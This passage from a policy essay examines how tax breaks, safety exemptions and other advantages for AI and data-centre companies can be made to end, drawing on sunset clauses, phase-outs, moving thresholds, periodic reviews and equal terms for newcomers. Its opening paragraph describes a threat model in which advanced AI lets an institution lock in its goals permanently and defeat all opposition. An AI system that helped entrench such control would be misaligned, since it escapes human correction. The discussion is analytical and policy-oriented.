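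Permanent control of the future is a separate concern. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in 2022 that very advanced AI could let an institution pursue the same goals for millions of years. Human officials die, and their successors may disagree with them, but software can keep exact copies of its instructions and check each new version against those copies. If such an institution were also strong enough to defeat any opposition, no later vote could remove it.

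A sales tax exemption could help a company gain permanent control only indirectly, by putting it ahead in a race where leads compound and the winner can escape government control. Evidence about taxes, prices and contracts is relevant to the economic argument, but even a long list of tax breaks would not show that a company will gain permanent control. Judging that requires evidence about what advanced AI could do and who would command it.

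### Making an advantage end

A sunset clause keeps a privilege from lasting through inattention, but it does not stop the people who benefit from lobbying to extend it. American copyrights have always had an end date, but in 1998 Congress added 20 years to those still in force, including those of long-dead authors. Copyrights on works published in 1923 ran out in 2019. Virginia's tax exemption for data centres is set to expire in 2035, but the legislature had already moved that date from 2020.

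Repeated renewals benefit lobbyists and the legislators they lobby. The federal tax credit for research began in 1981 as a temporary measure, and Congress extended it more than a dozen times before making it permanent in 2015. The legal scholar Rebecca Kysar argued in 2006 that expiring tax breaks let politicians repeatedly seek contributions from the same companies.

End dates can also deter investors. The federal tax credit for wind power expired at the end of 2012, and Congress renewed it within days. New wind capacity still fell from about 13 gigawatts in 2012 to about 1 in 2013, partly because developers had rushed to finish projects before the deadline and planned few for afterwards. Data centres also take years to plan, so a clause that expired every two years would be a poor way to limit their tax breaks. A single end date ten years away would disrupt investment less.

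Sunset clauses work worse for safety rules than for privileges, because companies must win a vote to keep an expiring tax break but only have to block one to let a safety rule lapse. In July 2023 the American programme that made chemical plants guard against terrorist attacks lapsed after one senator blocked a quick vote on its renewal, even though the House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it. Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill has the same weakness because of its seven-year limit.

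A phase-out avoids a sudden loss, but governments tend to leave the hardest part until last. In 1995 rich countries began a ten-year phase-out of their limits on textile imports. The agreement let them keep 49 per cent of the trade under the old system until the final day, and the United States and Europe left most of the important products until then. The limits ended on time in 2005, but Chinese exports then surged, and the United States and Europe soon negotiated new limits that lasted two or three years.

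Washington State's tax on replacement servers avoids a final step of that kind because the old advantage shrinks as owners replace their equipment. However, the tax also creates a mild new source bias by giving owners a reason to keep old servers a little longer.

Some rules need a moving threshold more than an end date. Since the 1970s, American companies have had to tell the government before completing a large merger. The $15 million threshold stayed fixed for more than two decades, so inflation brought smaller and smaller deals under the law. Congress raised it to $50 million from 2001, and it has risen with the size of the economy since 2005. The state AI laws don't adjust their thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue in this way. But raising a threshold can exempt harmful cases. Thomas Wollmann found in 2019 that mergers between competitors became more common among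 the deals that the 2001 change had exempted.

Pachocki has proposed another kind of moving limit, under which developers would adopt common thresholds based on pretraining loss and other measures. They would cross each one only when they could understand and monitor AI well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded by publishing Anthropic's own loss figures and welcomed shared measures, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve science problems and write code.

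Such a limit would let newcomers catch up while the leaders waited. But the leaders would probably reach the safety milestone first, because they have more researchers and better models to study. If they published their monitoring methods, others could reach it more easily.

Scheduled reviews make legislators look at a law again, and they have the most force when the law expires without them. Canada's banking law has had an expiry date since 1871, usually every ten years and, since 1992, every five. The 1967 revision removed a ceiling on interest rates for loans, and the 1980 revision let foreign banks open subsidiaries. Six banks still hold about nine-tenths of the country's bank assets, so regular review has not made the industry easy to enter. California reviews its AI definitions every year, but without such an expiry date. Frequent reviews also favour companies that can afford to send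 experts to every hearing.

The most direct remedy is to offer newcomers the same terms. Texas does this with its data centre exemption, while Iowa reserves permanent relief from electricity tax for older sites. Extending a tax break to newcomers costs the public more. Extending an exemption from a safety rule spreads the risk to more products, as the American route for medical devices did, so it is better to end that kind of exemption for everyone.

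Equal terms for newcomers are harder to arrange when a resource is scarce. At crowded European airports, an airline can keep a take-off or landing slot from one season to the next if it uses it at least 80 per cent of the time. New airlines get priority for up to half of the slots that become free, but at Heathrow very few do. In 2016 Oman Air reportedly paid $75 million for one pair of slots there. The usage rule releases some slots, but it has led airlines to fly nearly empty planes to keep theirs.

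Grid connections raise the same problem. After Ohio's regulator made new data centres pay for most of the power they reserved, requests to AEP Ohio fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. This suggests that many companies had been holding places in the queue they might never use. The charge frees capacity without encouraging companies to waste power, because running idle computers would not lower their bills. Extending it to older data centres when their contracts expire would give later developers a chance to use power that early ones have reserved but do not need.
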